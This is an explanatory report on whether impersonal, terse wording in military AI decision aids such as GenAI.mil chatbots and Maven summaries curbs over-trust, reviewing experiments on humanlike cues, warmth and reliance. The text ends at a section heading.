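# Impersonal, terse output styles as a check on over-trust in military decision aids

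## What is an impersonal output style, and why consider it for military aids?

An impersonal output style words and presents a computer's answers so that they do not resemble a person talking. Armed forces now give their staffs language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, usually in a friendly, conversational manner. Many of these tools serve as decision aids, which give a person information or a recommendation but leave the decision to that person. Critics fear that the friendly manner encourages over-trust, which is more trust than the aid's reliability warrants. An impersonal style would remove the friendly manner without changing the model's accuracy.

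Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human. A humanlike cue is a feature that encourages this habit, such as a name, a voice, the word "I", an apology or a greeting. Several cues together can make up a persona, the consistent character a system presents through its name, tone and way of referring to itself. A stripped style uses short, impersonal wording without these cues.

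*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), which introduces a numerical measure of humanlike tone, illustrates the difference with two answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. The plain answer is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." The very humanlike one is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." The second adds a courtesy, a first-person pronoun and a hedge, meaning wording that marks a statement as uncertain. The hedge complicates any test of style because "pretty sure", unlike "happy to help", indicates how far to rely on the answer. If people accepted the plain answer more often, either the missing hedge or the missing friendliness could be the reason.

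### The features a designer can change

A designer can switch most humanlike features on or off separately, although Cheng and colleagues observe that they often occur together and are hard to disentangle. Suppose a logistics officer asks an aid how long the fuel at a depot will last. The aid can speak the figure or print it. The screen can show the label "Fuel planner" or the name "Sam". The text can read "I estimate 36 hours" or "Estimate: 36 hours", where the only humanlike feature that changes is the pronoun.

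Courtesy and warmth are easy to confuse. Courtesy consists of formulas such as "please", "sorry" and "happy to help". Warmth is friendliness and apparent care for the user, as distinct from competence. A line like "Long night? Let's get this sorted" is warm but contains no polite formula. Chat differs from other formats in layout and sequence more than in wording. The officer may type follow-up questions into a running conversation, or fill in a form and receive one result, and either interface can return friendly sentences or bare figures.

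Terseness varies independently of all these. A long maintenance manual can be impersonal throughout, and a reply as short as "Sure thing, boss!" can be friendly. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" counts as humanlike even though it is shorter than the plain answer. They also class as impersonal a reply that uses "I" to deny having feelings. An experiment that removes the name, the pronoun, the courtesies and half the words at once can show that the combined change has an effect, but not which part caused it.

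### What military staffs use now

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel access to commercial language models. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok model joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A dispute over contract terms on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons kept Anthropic's Claude out. The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Department officials said that the core of ChatGPT Mil "centers on chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs" (versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular job). They also promised "a familiar commercial experience", which suggests that the chatbots talk to staff officers at work in much the same way as they talk to consumers at home.

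Use of the portal has grown quickly. It had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. In September, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure from a senior official. Most of the work is paperwork. OpenAI intends ChatGPT on the portal to summarise policy and guidance, draft and review procurement documents, produce internal reports and compliance checklists, and help with research and planning, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, while some officials worried about invented facts and others doubted that it could do much beyond office work.

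The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the same department, is used closer to combat. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. An agreement of 1 October opened the system to every Marine Corps command, and Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

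Much of Maven's output has no persona to remove. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around possible targets, blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender that proposes a weapon for each target. Style becomes a choice where the system produces prose. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that during the Iran campaign, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built two such Maven tools. One summarised diplomatic cables likely to affect access, basing and overflight, and the other gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The article relays a single official's interview with another outlet, and nobody has independently confirmed the time saved. If a summary drops an overflight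 restriction and the reader does not open the cable, the error passes into the plan.

### The case that anthropomorphism matters in military teams

Soldiers may have more reason than most people to treat a machine as a companion. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, bases this argument on a psychological theory by Epley and colleagues, which names three conditions that make anthropomorphism more likely. People know far more about other people than about machines, so human motives are the explanation that comes to mind most easily. They also anthropomorphise more when they badly want to understand or predict what a thing will do, and when they lack human company. Johnson expects military service to strengthen the tendency because survival depends on the cohesion of the team, threat and isolation are common, and the workings of machine learning are obscure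 even to people with strong reasons to understand them. Developers also encourage anthropomorphism, because humanlike features can help users cope with too much information and can win acceptance for a new system.

Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, warns that personnel who think an AI system is more capable than it is may fall into what psychologists call social loafing, putting in less effort because a teammate seems to be doing the work. He names target acquisition, intelligence gathering and battlefield assessment as tasks at risk. He adds that people feel less responsible for a task's outcome when the interface is humanlike, and blame the machine when it fails. He also allows that humanlike decisions by a machine might have the opposite effect, increasing the responsibility that others assign to its designers and human teammates.

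The argument is plausible, but there is little military evidence for it. Johnson writes that he draws mainly on civilian research because there are few unclassified military studies, and he describes much of his discussion as "conceptual and speculative". The essay, also by Johnson, restates the argument and so adds no independent support. Many of his examples are drones and robots that fight beside people, which are quite different from a paragraph on a staff officer's screen.

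One of Johnson's examples counts against the impersonal style as a remedy for over-trust. He notes that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. Brakes have no humanlike cues, so this kind of complacency comes from experience with a device that works, and plainer wording may do little about it. Johnson himself recommends training, monitoring and human oversight rather than removing all humanlike cues, and he thinks some cues can help pilots anticipate what an automated aircraft will do.

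### Older advice against humanlike machines

Computer scientists argued over humanlike software decades before language models reached the public. Shneiderman (1993), in *Beyond intelligent machines*, held that users want a sense of direct and immediate control over computers, which differs from how they deal with people. He also published *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (1993). Cheng and colleagues summarise his view that language giving technology human qualities can mislead users, confuse them and undermine their sense of their own humanity. They illustrate the difference with two versions of an opening screen, the impersonal "This is a multiple choice exercise" and the humanlike "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions."

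The view had opponents from the start. Brenda Laurel, a designer and writer on computer interfaces, argued against it in *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (1992), her paper for a conference debate with Shneiderman.

Shneiderman has since applied his rule to chatbots. In a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill, excerpted on the website FlowingData, he objects to a ChatGPT refusal that began "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you". He proposed a sentence stating that OpenAI had designed the model not to respond to such requests. His version is longer, but he says it makes clear who is responsible by attributing the decision to the company instead of an "I".

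Responsibility is also the first concern of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA lists "Avoid Personification" among its guiding principles and tells readers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA argues that personifying AI blurs responsibility, which belongs to the designer, developer or human operator and never to the software, and that it misleads pilots about how automation fails. Pilots need to know the automation's modes and malfunctions, and a machine doing a human's job does not fail the way a human does. The FAA therefore refuses to call AI a copilot or crew member, although it accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions, and it avoids speaking of trust in AI.

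The FAA's principle is the closest thing to official backing for an impersonal style in a safety-critical field, but it offers only partial support. It covers how engineers and regulators think and write about AI in civil aircraft, and doesn't specify how to word messages on a display. The FAA bases it on long experience with automation and cites no experiment in which a persona changed what pilots did. Shneiderman's rule is also a position about good design, and neither source establishes how people behave when the persona is removed.

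### More accurate trust, or only less of it

Trust in a decision aid is different from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the aid will help under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, and researchers measure it by recording whether the user follows it. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Calibration of trust is how closely a user's trust matches the aid's real reliability.

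What people say about an aid can differ from how they use it. An officer may rate an aid highly and still check every grid reference because procedure demands it, while another may call the same aid unreliable and paste its summary into a briefing that starts in ten minutes. A questionnaire after a task usually yields one judgement of the aid as a whole, but over-reliance happens at particular answers. Researchers can detect it only by knowing which answers were wrong and watching what people did with them. People may also rate a friendly system higher simply because it is pleasant, without treating its advice any differently.

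Even a record of behaviour can mislead if it shows only how often people follow the aid. In an invented case, an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

| Case | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
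| Friendly style | 76 | 15 | 91 | 81 |
| Stripped style, users warier of everything | 64 | 12 | 76 | 72 |
| Stripped style, users better at spotting errors | 76 | 8 | 84 | 88 |

Both stripped versions reduce over-reliance and might lower scores on a trust questionnaire equally, but only one improves decisions. Users who become warier of every recommendation accept three fewer bad ones but reject twelve more good ones, which leaves them less accurate than the aid alone. This trade-off is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a good one. That may well be true of a decision to strike, but it is less clear for the choice of a supply route, where delay also does harm.

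An impersonal, terse style may lower trust without making it more accurate, because removing a greeting gives the user no new information about which recommendations are wrong. It also might not lower trust at all. Some people apply a machine heuristic, the assumption that output is objective and accurate because a machine produced it, and an answer that looks like an instrument reading may strengthen that assumption.

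## Did humanlike voices, names and manners raise trust in earlier machines?

Researchers were testing humanlike computers by the 1990s. In their experiments, humanlike cues often raised the trust people reported but less often changed whether people followed the machine's advice. Most participants were students or other civilians. Many of the machines were robots, cars or pictures on a screen, which differ from written advice.

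### Three theories and what they predict

The best-known theory holds that people apply the social rules they use with each other to computers. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set it out in *The Media Equation* (1996), arguing that people do not automatically distinguish real life from an imitation of it on a screen, and so respond socially without deliberating. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, including experiments that Nass helped to run. In those experiments, people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

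If a cue triggers the response, removing the cue should weaken it, but the removal would have to be thorough because a label alone was enough to produce an effect. According to the theory, the response depends on social cues and some appearance of agency. An aid that writes in sentences and proposes courses of action keeps a little of both, even without a name. Haresamudram and colleagues report that other researchers have reproduced the theory's results inconsistently, and that some think the social response occurs with unfamiliar technology and fades as people come to understand it. If so, a stripped-down style would help new users most and experienced users little.

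Epley and colleagues, whose theory Johnson applied to soldiers, attribute much of anthropomorphism to the user's poor understanding of the machine, need to predict its behaviour and lack of company. Removing a name from the screen does not make an officer less isolated, so on this theory a stripped style should achieve less among the people most inclined to anthropomorphise, and it could even backfire. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, draw on research in which people attribute mental states especially to agents that act unpredictably or look like someone to connect with. A plain label removes the social appearance, but a terse answer without reasons may make the aid harder to predict.

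A more recent theory gives humanlike cues a much smaller role. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, define trust as a person's confidence in being able to predict when the automation will err. Under this definition, a humanlike cue should improve trust calibration only if it helps the person make that prediction. A face or a friendly name may raise a newcomer's expectations, but experience of the machine's errors should soon correct them. Removing the face would therefore make little lasting difference, but users would become worse at spotting errors if they lost a hesitant tone that accompanied doubtful answers.

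### Advisers that grew less reliable

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) makes the strongest claim that humanlike cues matter. It reports three experiments in which participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers fell less as the errors accumulated. The paper calls this "trust resilience", meaning resistance to a breakdown in trust. The difference between advisers was larger when participants faced more uncertainty.

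They also tried humanlike trust repair, which is behaviour, such as an apology, meant to restore trust after an error. It largely erased the differences between the advisers. This suggests that an adviser's manner after a mistake can have much of the same effect as a humanlike appearance, so a designer who removed the avatar but kept the apologies might change very little.

Resilient trust can be useful, because a user who abandons a good aid after a single error loses the benefit of its later correct answers. In these experiments, however, the advice was getting worse, and someone whose trust stays high while reliability falls is moving towards over-trust. A military equivalent would be a fuel planner that relies on consumption tables nobody has updated since the unit changed vehicles. Its estimates become less accurate each week, and its users ought to lose confidence in it at the same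 rate.

One common explanation is that people expect and forgive human mistakes, but expect machines to be right and so judge their errors more harshly. This would make a plain machine's errors more noticeable, as advocates of an impersonal style want. But users would also start with high expectations of a plain machine, a form of the machine heuristic, and those expectations could do harm before the first visible error.

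A replication has since cast doubt on the resilience effect. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, asked 60 participants to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. In each trial, participants guessed alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer, so the study recorded both a stated judgement and a decision. Every participant worked with four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer), whose reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and then to zero. The study also varied whether participants first watched a video introducing the agents.

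Hapsari and colleagues hypothesized that humanlike features would reduce the loss of trust. Trust declined differently from agent to agent, but they found little evidence of trust resilience with any of them. The replication is inconclusive because they published it as a one-page abstract without effect sizes, and its participants were learning vocabulary from teaching agents. Each participant also met all four agents, so seeing one fail may have made them suspicious of the others. Even so, designers cannot treat trust resilience as an established drawback of humanlike software when a direct attempt to reproduce it failed.

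### Faces and wording on decision aids

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, tested something closer to a person using written advice. They recruited 45 undergraduates and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, and asked them 30 questions about managing the disease. A third worked without help. The others used a simulated smartphone app that recommended an answer to each question and showed either a picture of gears or a photograph of a smiling female doctor. Both versions worked identically.

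The app gave wrong advice on 10 of the 30 questions, starting with the eighth so that users could build some trust first. A participant could agree, disagree, or "peek" at the other possible answers, which used up 30 seconds. Pak and colleagues turned these choices into a four-point scale of dependence, from disagreeing (1) to agreeing without looking at the alternatives (4). They also asked participants to rate their trust after every question.

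| Average result | Younger, gears | Younger, doctor | Older, gears | Older, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence on the app (1 to 4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| Seconds per question | 43 | 27 | 78 | 76 |

The photograph raised stated trust only among the younger participants, but raised dependence in both age groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two apps. Pak and colleagues present faster answers as a benefit of the photograph, although their comparison of the apps found no significant difference in time.

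A participant who agreed with every recommendation would have scored 67% for accuracy, slightly more than any of the four groups achieved. People without the app scored 49% (younger) and 54% (older), so the advice helped, but on average users' own judgement did not improve on it. The dependence scale also treats agreement with right and wrong advice alike. The experiment therefore shows that a photograph can make people rely more on an aid, but not whether the extra agreement was with wrong advice.

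In *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) had participants cooperate towards a joint goal over a series of decisions with a partner that appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Participants gave the more humanlike partners higher trust ratings but were no more likely to adopt their advice. Only the quality of the advice changed how often they took it. If this result held for a staff officer's software, removing the persona would lower the officer's trust ratings but not change how often the officer followed its advice.

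Both experiments changed how an adviser looked, whereas a terse, impersonal style mostly changes how it words its answers. Jensen and colleagues (2020) compared a machine-like communication style with a humanlike one. The style affected how humanlike the machine seemed, but did not necessarily affect stated trust or compliance.

A machine's apparent rank may also affect how much people in armed forces trust it. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, had 31 people play a simplified air-traffic-control game with artificial teammates. Each teammate was humanlike or machine-like and had one, two or three stars, which marked it as the player's subordinate, peer or superior. Players trusted low-ranking humanlike teammates more, as measured by acceptance of their recommendations, and blamed them less. This is one of the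 few experiments in which a humanlike manner affected what people did, and it suggests that a persona's apparent status matters as well as its friendliness. A small study of a game is weak evidence about a headquarters, where a real superior may have ordered the staff to use the tool.

### Names and voices

The experiment on names and voices that researchers cite most readily is from *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which put 100 people with an average age of 26 in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female identity and a recorded human voice.

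The second group also heard a human voice, because the experimenter sat with them and followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to switch them on and explained what was about to happen. Iris's recordings followed the same script with small changes. The experiment therefore compared information from a person with information that seemed to come from the car. It did not compare a talking machine with a silent or text-only one.

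After a first drive, participants in both self-driving cars rated their trust in the car higher than drivers of the ordinary car did. Ratings for Iris were somewhat higher than those for the unnamed car, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 33 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Only one person, a driver of the ordinary car, avoided the collision. People in the Iris group had a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled to observers who watched the videos. Waytz and colleagues treated these reactions as a measure of behavioural trust, on which Iris scored about two thirds of a standard deviation above the unnamed car.

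Staying calm in a crash does not show that someone would choose to rely on the car. Nobody in the study had to choose between following the car and using their own judgement at a critical moment, and the car made no error for them to catch. The measure of calmness is also imprecise, since heart rate and visible startle were only weakly correlated (0.28). The Iris group blamed the car and its makers less for the collision than the group with the unnamed car did. However, the other driver was clearly at fault, so this finding may not extend to accidents that a machine causes.

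Carter and colleagues tested voice in a more military setting, although their participants were 98 Australian undergraduates. The students classified 96 images of ships, seen through a simulated submarine periscope, as warships or merchant vessels on one of eight headings. An aid called SAM gave them advice that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Students could accept its advice or reject it and enter their own answer.

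Every version of SAM had a male name and a recorded human voice, but students saw either a humanoid robot or a bare camera lens. Depending on the version, the voice stayed monotone, rose and fell at random, or used a falling tone for correct information and a rising, questioning tone for whichever part was wrong.

Students rated the robot face and both voices with varied intonation as more humanlike. But the face made no detectable difference to their stated trust, how accurately they used the advice, or their confidence in accepting it. Informative intonation improved all three compared with both monotone and random intonation. Random intonation sounded more human than the monotone but brought no benefit, which fits the prediction that only the information matters.

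This experiment is the most useful one for judging a terse, impersonal style because it separates a humanlike manner from the message it carries. However, it favors the informative voice, because SAM's tone identified every error and even which half of the answer contained it. No real aid can detect its own mistakes so reliably. Carter and colleagues expect any medium that communicates the chance of error to help, so a printed "Confidence: low" might work as well as a questioning voice. Their students did not see such a label, so comparing the two is an obvious next experiment.

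There is little evidence on spoken cockpit warnings, which would be the natural military precedent. Carter and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that had systematically varied how humanlike a voice was, rather than whether there was one. Haresamudram and colleagues later did this for social robots and smart speakers, using videos of an agent with one of two bodies and one of four voices, ranging from less to more human. Both body and voice changed how humanlike the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. Participants watched someone else's interaction and filled in questionnaires, so the study cannot show what people would do with the agent's advice.

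Warmth in a voice may affect trust differently from humanness in general. Haresamudram and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2020) in which a "smiling" voice increased trust and sustained it despite evidence that the speaker did not deserve it. Advocates of impersonal output would most want to prevent this kind of lasting, undeserved trust. The result suggests that removing the cheerfulness from a voice could matter more than making it sound synthetic.

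### What "etiquette" meant in a flight simulator

Pak and colleagues built partly on an experiment by Parasuraman and Miller (2004), which tested whether etiquette matters in machines with no face, voice or personality, such as the systems that monitor an aircraft's engines. Etiquette in the experiment meant timing rather than polite wording.

Sixteen people, some of them private pilots, took part in a flight simulator experiment. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. The system sent text messages telling them which readings to check, and they had to diagnose the fault. Its advice was right for either six or eight faults out of ten.

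In the good-etiquette version, the system gave a five-second warning before each message and sent no message if the participant was already making the check. It also waited for one query to finish before suggesting the next. In the poor-etiquette version, the system gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged the next query too early. One participant said they hated the constant interruptions in the middle of a diagnosis.

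Good etiquette improved both diagnosis and trust ratings at each level of reliability. It nearly made up for poorer advice, as people with the considerate 60% reliable system diagnosed faults almost as well as people with the intrusive 80% reliable system. The difference between those two conditions was not significant, but 16 participants are too few to show that they were equal. People performed best with the system that was both reliable and considerate.

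The most likely explanation is that badly timed messages disrupted a busy person's work. However, in a further test with four participants, general reminders that interrupted people without nagging them about a particular step did no measurable harm. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that rudeness mattered more than interruption alone, although four people are too few to support a finding of no effect.

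The result is mostly encouraging for an impersonal military aid, because none of the good etiquette required a persona. An aid can hold back a routine message while an officer is typing, give notice before an alert and avoid repeating instructions, all in bare technical prose. A cheerful name doesn't prevent an aid from interrupting at the wrong moment. The experiment is not evidence that polite words increase trust.

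Parasuraman and Miller also discussed a case of over-trust in a machine that had no humanlike cues to remove. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its satellite-navigation antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and no longer corrected for wind and tide. Nothing on the bridge made the change conspicuous, and the officers kept trusting a map display that was miles off. The US National Transportation Safety Board named over-reliance on the automation as part of the probable cause. A human navigator would have been expected to report losing the signal, and the crew took the lack of a conspicuous warning to mean that all was well.

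### The average effect

Individual experiments disagree widely, so the average across many of them is a better guide. Roesler and colleagues (2021) combined 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants. According to Haresamudram and colleagues, Roesler's team found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's interaction with robots and on how trustworthy they perceived the robots to be. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, which would mean that the average person in the humanlike condition reported more trust than about 69% of people in the plain condition.

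This average probably overstates what a designer could expect from rewording text. A robot has a body, moves and shares a room with the user, so giving it humanlike features changes far more than adding "I" to a sentence does. In an older analysis, Yee and colleagues (2007) examined 25 studies of faces on computer interfaces, which are closer to an office aid. Pak and colleagues report that the analysis found a correlation of 0.16 between having a humanlike face and people's subjective responses, and 0.09 with performance. If the groups were of equal size, the average person with the face would score higher than about 63% of people without it on ratings and about 57% on performance, where 50% would mean no effect. Carter and colleagues summarise the same analysis slightly differently, putting the effect on both kinds of measure at about 2% of the variation, but a large change in behaviour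 is unlikely on either account.

Later experiments in Carter and colleagues' review had similar results. Humanlike features had no effect on behaviour with a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes or an industrial robot. In an investment game, players preferred partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. Some features lowered stated trust, such as an industrial robot's face that people found distracting. Carter and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust is inconsistent, often small and usually found only in what people say.

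### Why ratings moved more often than behaviour

Rating an aid and deciding whether to rely on it require different judgements. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that the emotions that shape human relationships may also shape relationships with automation. *Brains or Beauty*, which examines trust in software agents, divides trust into an affective part, based on a sense of care and security, and a cognitive part, based on reasoning and evidence. A pleasant face or voice can improve the general feeling that a questionnaire records. Someone deciding whether a particular ship is a warship can also draw on the image in front of them and their memory of the aid's last mistake.

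A rise in trust may also be too small to change a decision. In Pak and colleagues' data, participants agreed with the app 80% of the time when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in the answer, and 34% of the time when it did not. This pattern suggests that a friendlier picture changes the outcome only when trust and self-confidence are already close. An officer who is sure the bridge is down will reject advice to cross it, whatever the style. The figures do not prove that trust caused the agreement, because participants gave both ratings after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choice.

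Some of the rise in ratings may be an artefact of the experiment. Yee and colleagues worried that participants who see a humanlike face guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Pak and colleagues replied that their participants saw only one version of the app and so could not compare versions. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because participants could still guess the desired answer from a smiling doctor without seeing another version.

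There are exceptions to the pattern of humanlike cues changing users' stated trust but not their behavior. Pak and colleagues' older participants depended more on the app with the doctor but did not report trusting it more. Waytz and colleagues found a clear difference in physical reactions but not in ratings. Asking users whether a persona influences them would have missed both effects.

Feedback is probably the largest difference between these experiments and work in a headquarters. Pak and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right. With such quick correction, people's experience of an adviser can outweigh its appearance, as Carter and colleagues theorised. A staff officer who passes on a faulty summary of a diplomatic cable may learn of the mistake days later, or never. De Visser and colleagues found that humanlike advisers had the largest advantage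 under uncertainty, so the weak effects on behaviour in experiments with quick feedback may understate a persona's effect where nobody checks the answers.

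## Do people accept more errors from a warm or chatty language model?

Since 2024, several teams have varied the manner of a language model's answers while keeping the content the same, which was hard to do with robots and talking cars. In one experiment, people agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm, but the statistics are fragile, and a second experiment by the same team found no detectable change in people's decisions. Greetings raised reliance by less than 2%. In a game with real incentives, giving a chatbot a whole humanlike persona made no difference to how much people entrusted to it. The evidence on speech, the pronoun "I" and the chat format consists of ratings. None of these studies set out to recruit military staff, and none used a military task.

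### Warmth and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its final sample was 199 people aged 19 to 78, recruited through the site Prolific, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The questions had checkable answers that chatbots tend to get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random.

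The two groups of participants saw the same answers in different styles. GPT-4.1, the model behind the chatbot, first wrote neutral answers, and a version instructed to be warm then rewrote them. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The experiment recorded which option participants finally chose and whether they checked it first.

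Making the chatbot warm roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with its wrong answers (log-odds coefficient 0.72, standard error 0.33, p = 0.030), but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% increase in the odds to almost a fourfold increase. For a typical participant and question, these figures imply that agreement rose from about 35% to about 53%, though anything from 37% to 68% for the warm chatbot would also fit the data.

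Yazan and colleagues tested warmth in five statistical models of accuracy and agreement, and only its effect on agreement when the chatbot was wrong passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They had predicted that warmth would raise agreement overall, but that effect fell short of the threshold (p = 0.077). They stress the result for wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, p = 0.057). Because the two estimates are so close, the data give no reason to think that warmth works specifically on errors. It may make people more inclined to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

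If so, removing warmth would make users warier of all answers rather than better at spotting mistakes. The same models give estimates that a typical participant accepted about 75% of right answers from the neutral chatbot and 85% from the warm one. On these figures, the neutral style prevented 18 acceptances per 100 wrong answers and lost 10 per 100 right ones. That is a net benefit when half the answers are wrong, as they were here. If an aid were right nine times in ten and its users behaved the same way, the neutral style would prevent users from accepting about two wrong answers and about nine right ones in every 100. The estimates are too imprecise to plan with, and people would probably treat a more reliable aid differently, but whether the neutral style helps more than it harms depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong.

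Warmth had no significant effect on how often participants chose the right option, either overall or when the chatbot was wrong. The four-option format helps explain the apparent contradiction, because participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of two other wrong ones if they didn't know the right one.

Another weakness is that the analysis controlled for several ratings participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers, including their trust in chatbots and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. If a cheerful manner works partly by raising that trust or making the chatbot look more capable, controlling for those ratings would remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, so the true effect could be larger than the reported one. It could also be smaller, because adjusting for something the experiment influenced can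 distort an estimate in either direction.

The browser records showed no sign that warmth stopped people from checking the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit: of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and people with more general trust in chatbots checked less. When the chatbot was wrong, the strongest predictor of agreement was whether the participant thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. A difference of one standard deviation in that rating changed agreement more than twice as much as the warm style did. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

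The neutral chatbot was fairly friendly. Participants rated its warmth 4.78 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and rated the warm version 5.66. Yazan and colleagues gave the neutral chatbot no instructions about conversational style because GPT-4.1 already answered factual questions in a fairly neutral tone. The experiment therefore compared a model's ordinary manner with a warmer one. It did not test a less warm manner, so a staff considering a stripped-down style would have to assume that the effect continues in that direction.

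### The same cue in an argument with experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested warmth again, with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read that an imaginary city, Harborview, planned a flood barrier and that a group of experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

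The assistant had the same counterarguments for every participant but used one of four styles. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. In each tone, it either explained the arguments plainly or tied them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation.

Warmth did not detectably change people's decisions (coefficient -0.042, p = 0.607). Among those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they talked to. The neutral assistant without personal references lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the drop about 7 points smaller on the 100-point scale, while adding both left it about the same.

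Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent. They tested neither explanation. They also cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model that imitated the speech of their own social group. A planning aid that used barracks slang might lose credibility in the same way.

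In Harborview, the plainest assistant persuaded more than half of the participants who had sided with the experts to change their minds, which is a concern for anyone who expects a plain tone to protect users. A staff officer may well face a similar conflict between an engineer's assessment of a bridge and a language model's objections to it. However, neither side in the scenario was correct by design, so the experiment measured deference to the assistant, not over-reliance. Participants also had nothing personal at stake and only stated their approval on a survey.

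The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. In the first, participants who searched the web often found sources that contradicted the chatbot, and the researchers think warmth sways people when they are unsure. In the second, everyone heard one argument and made a yes-or-no choice, which a small shift in confidence may not have changed. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because the first result only narrowly passed its statistical threshold.

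### Where warmth changes the ratings

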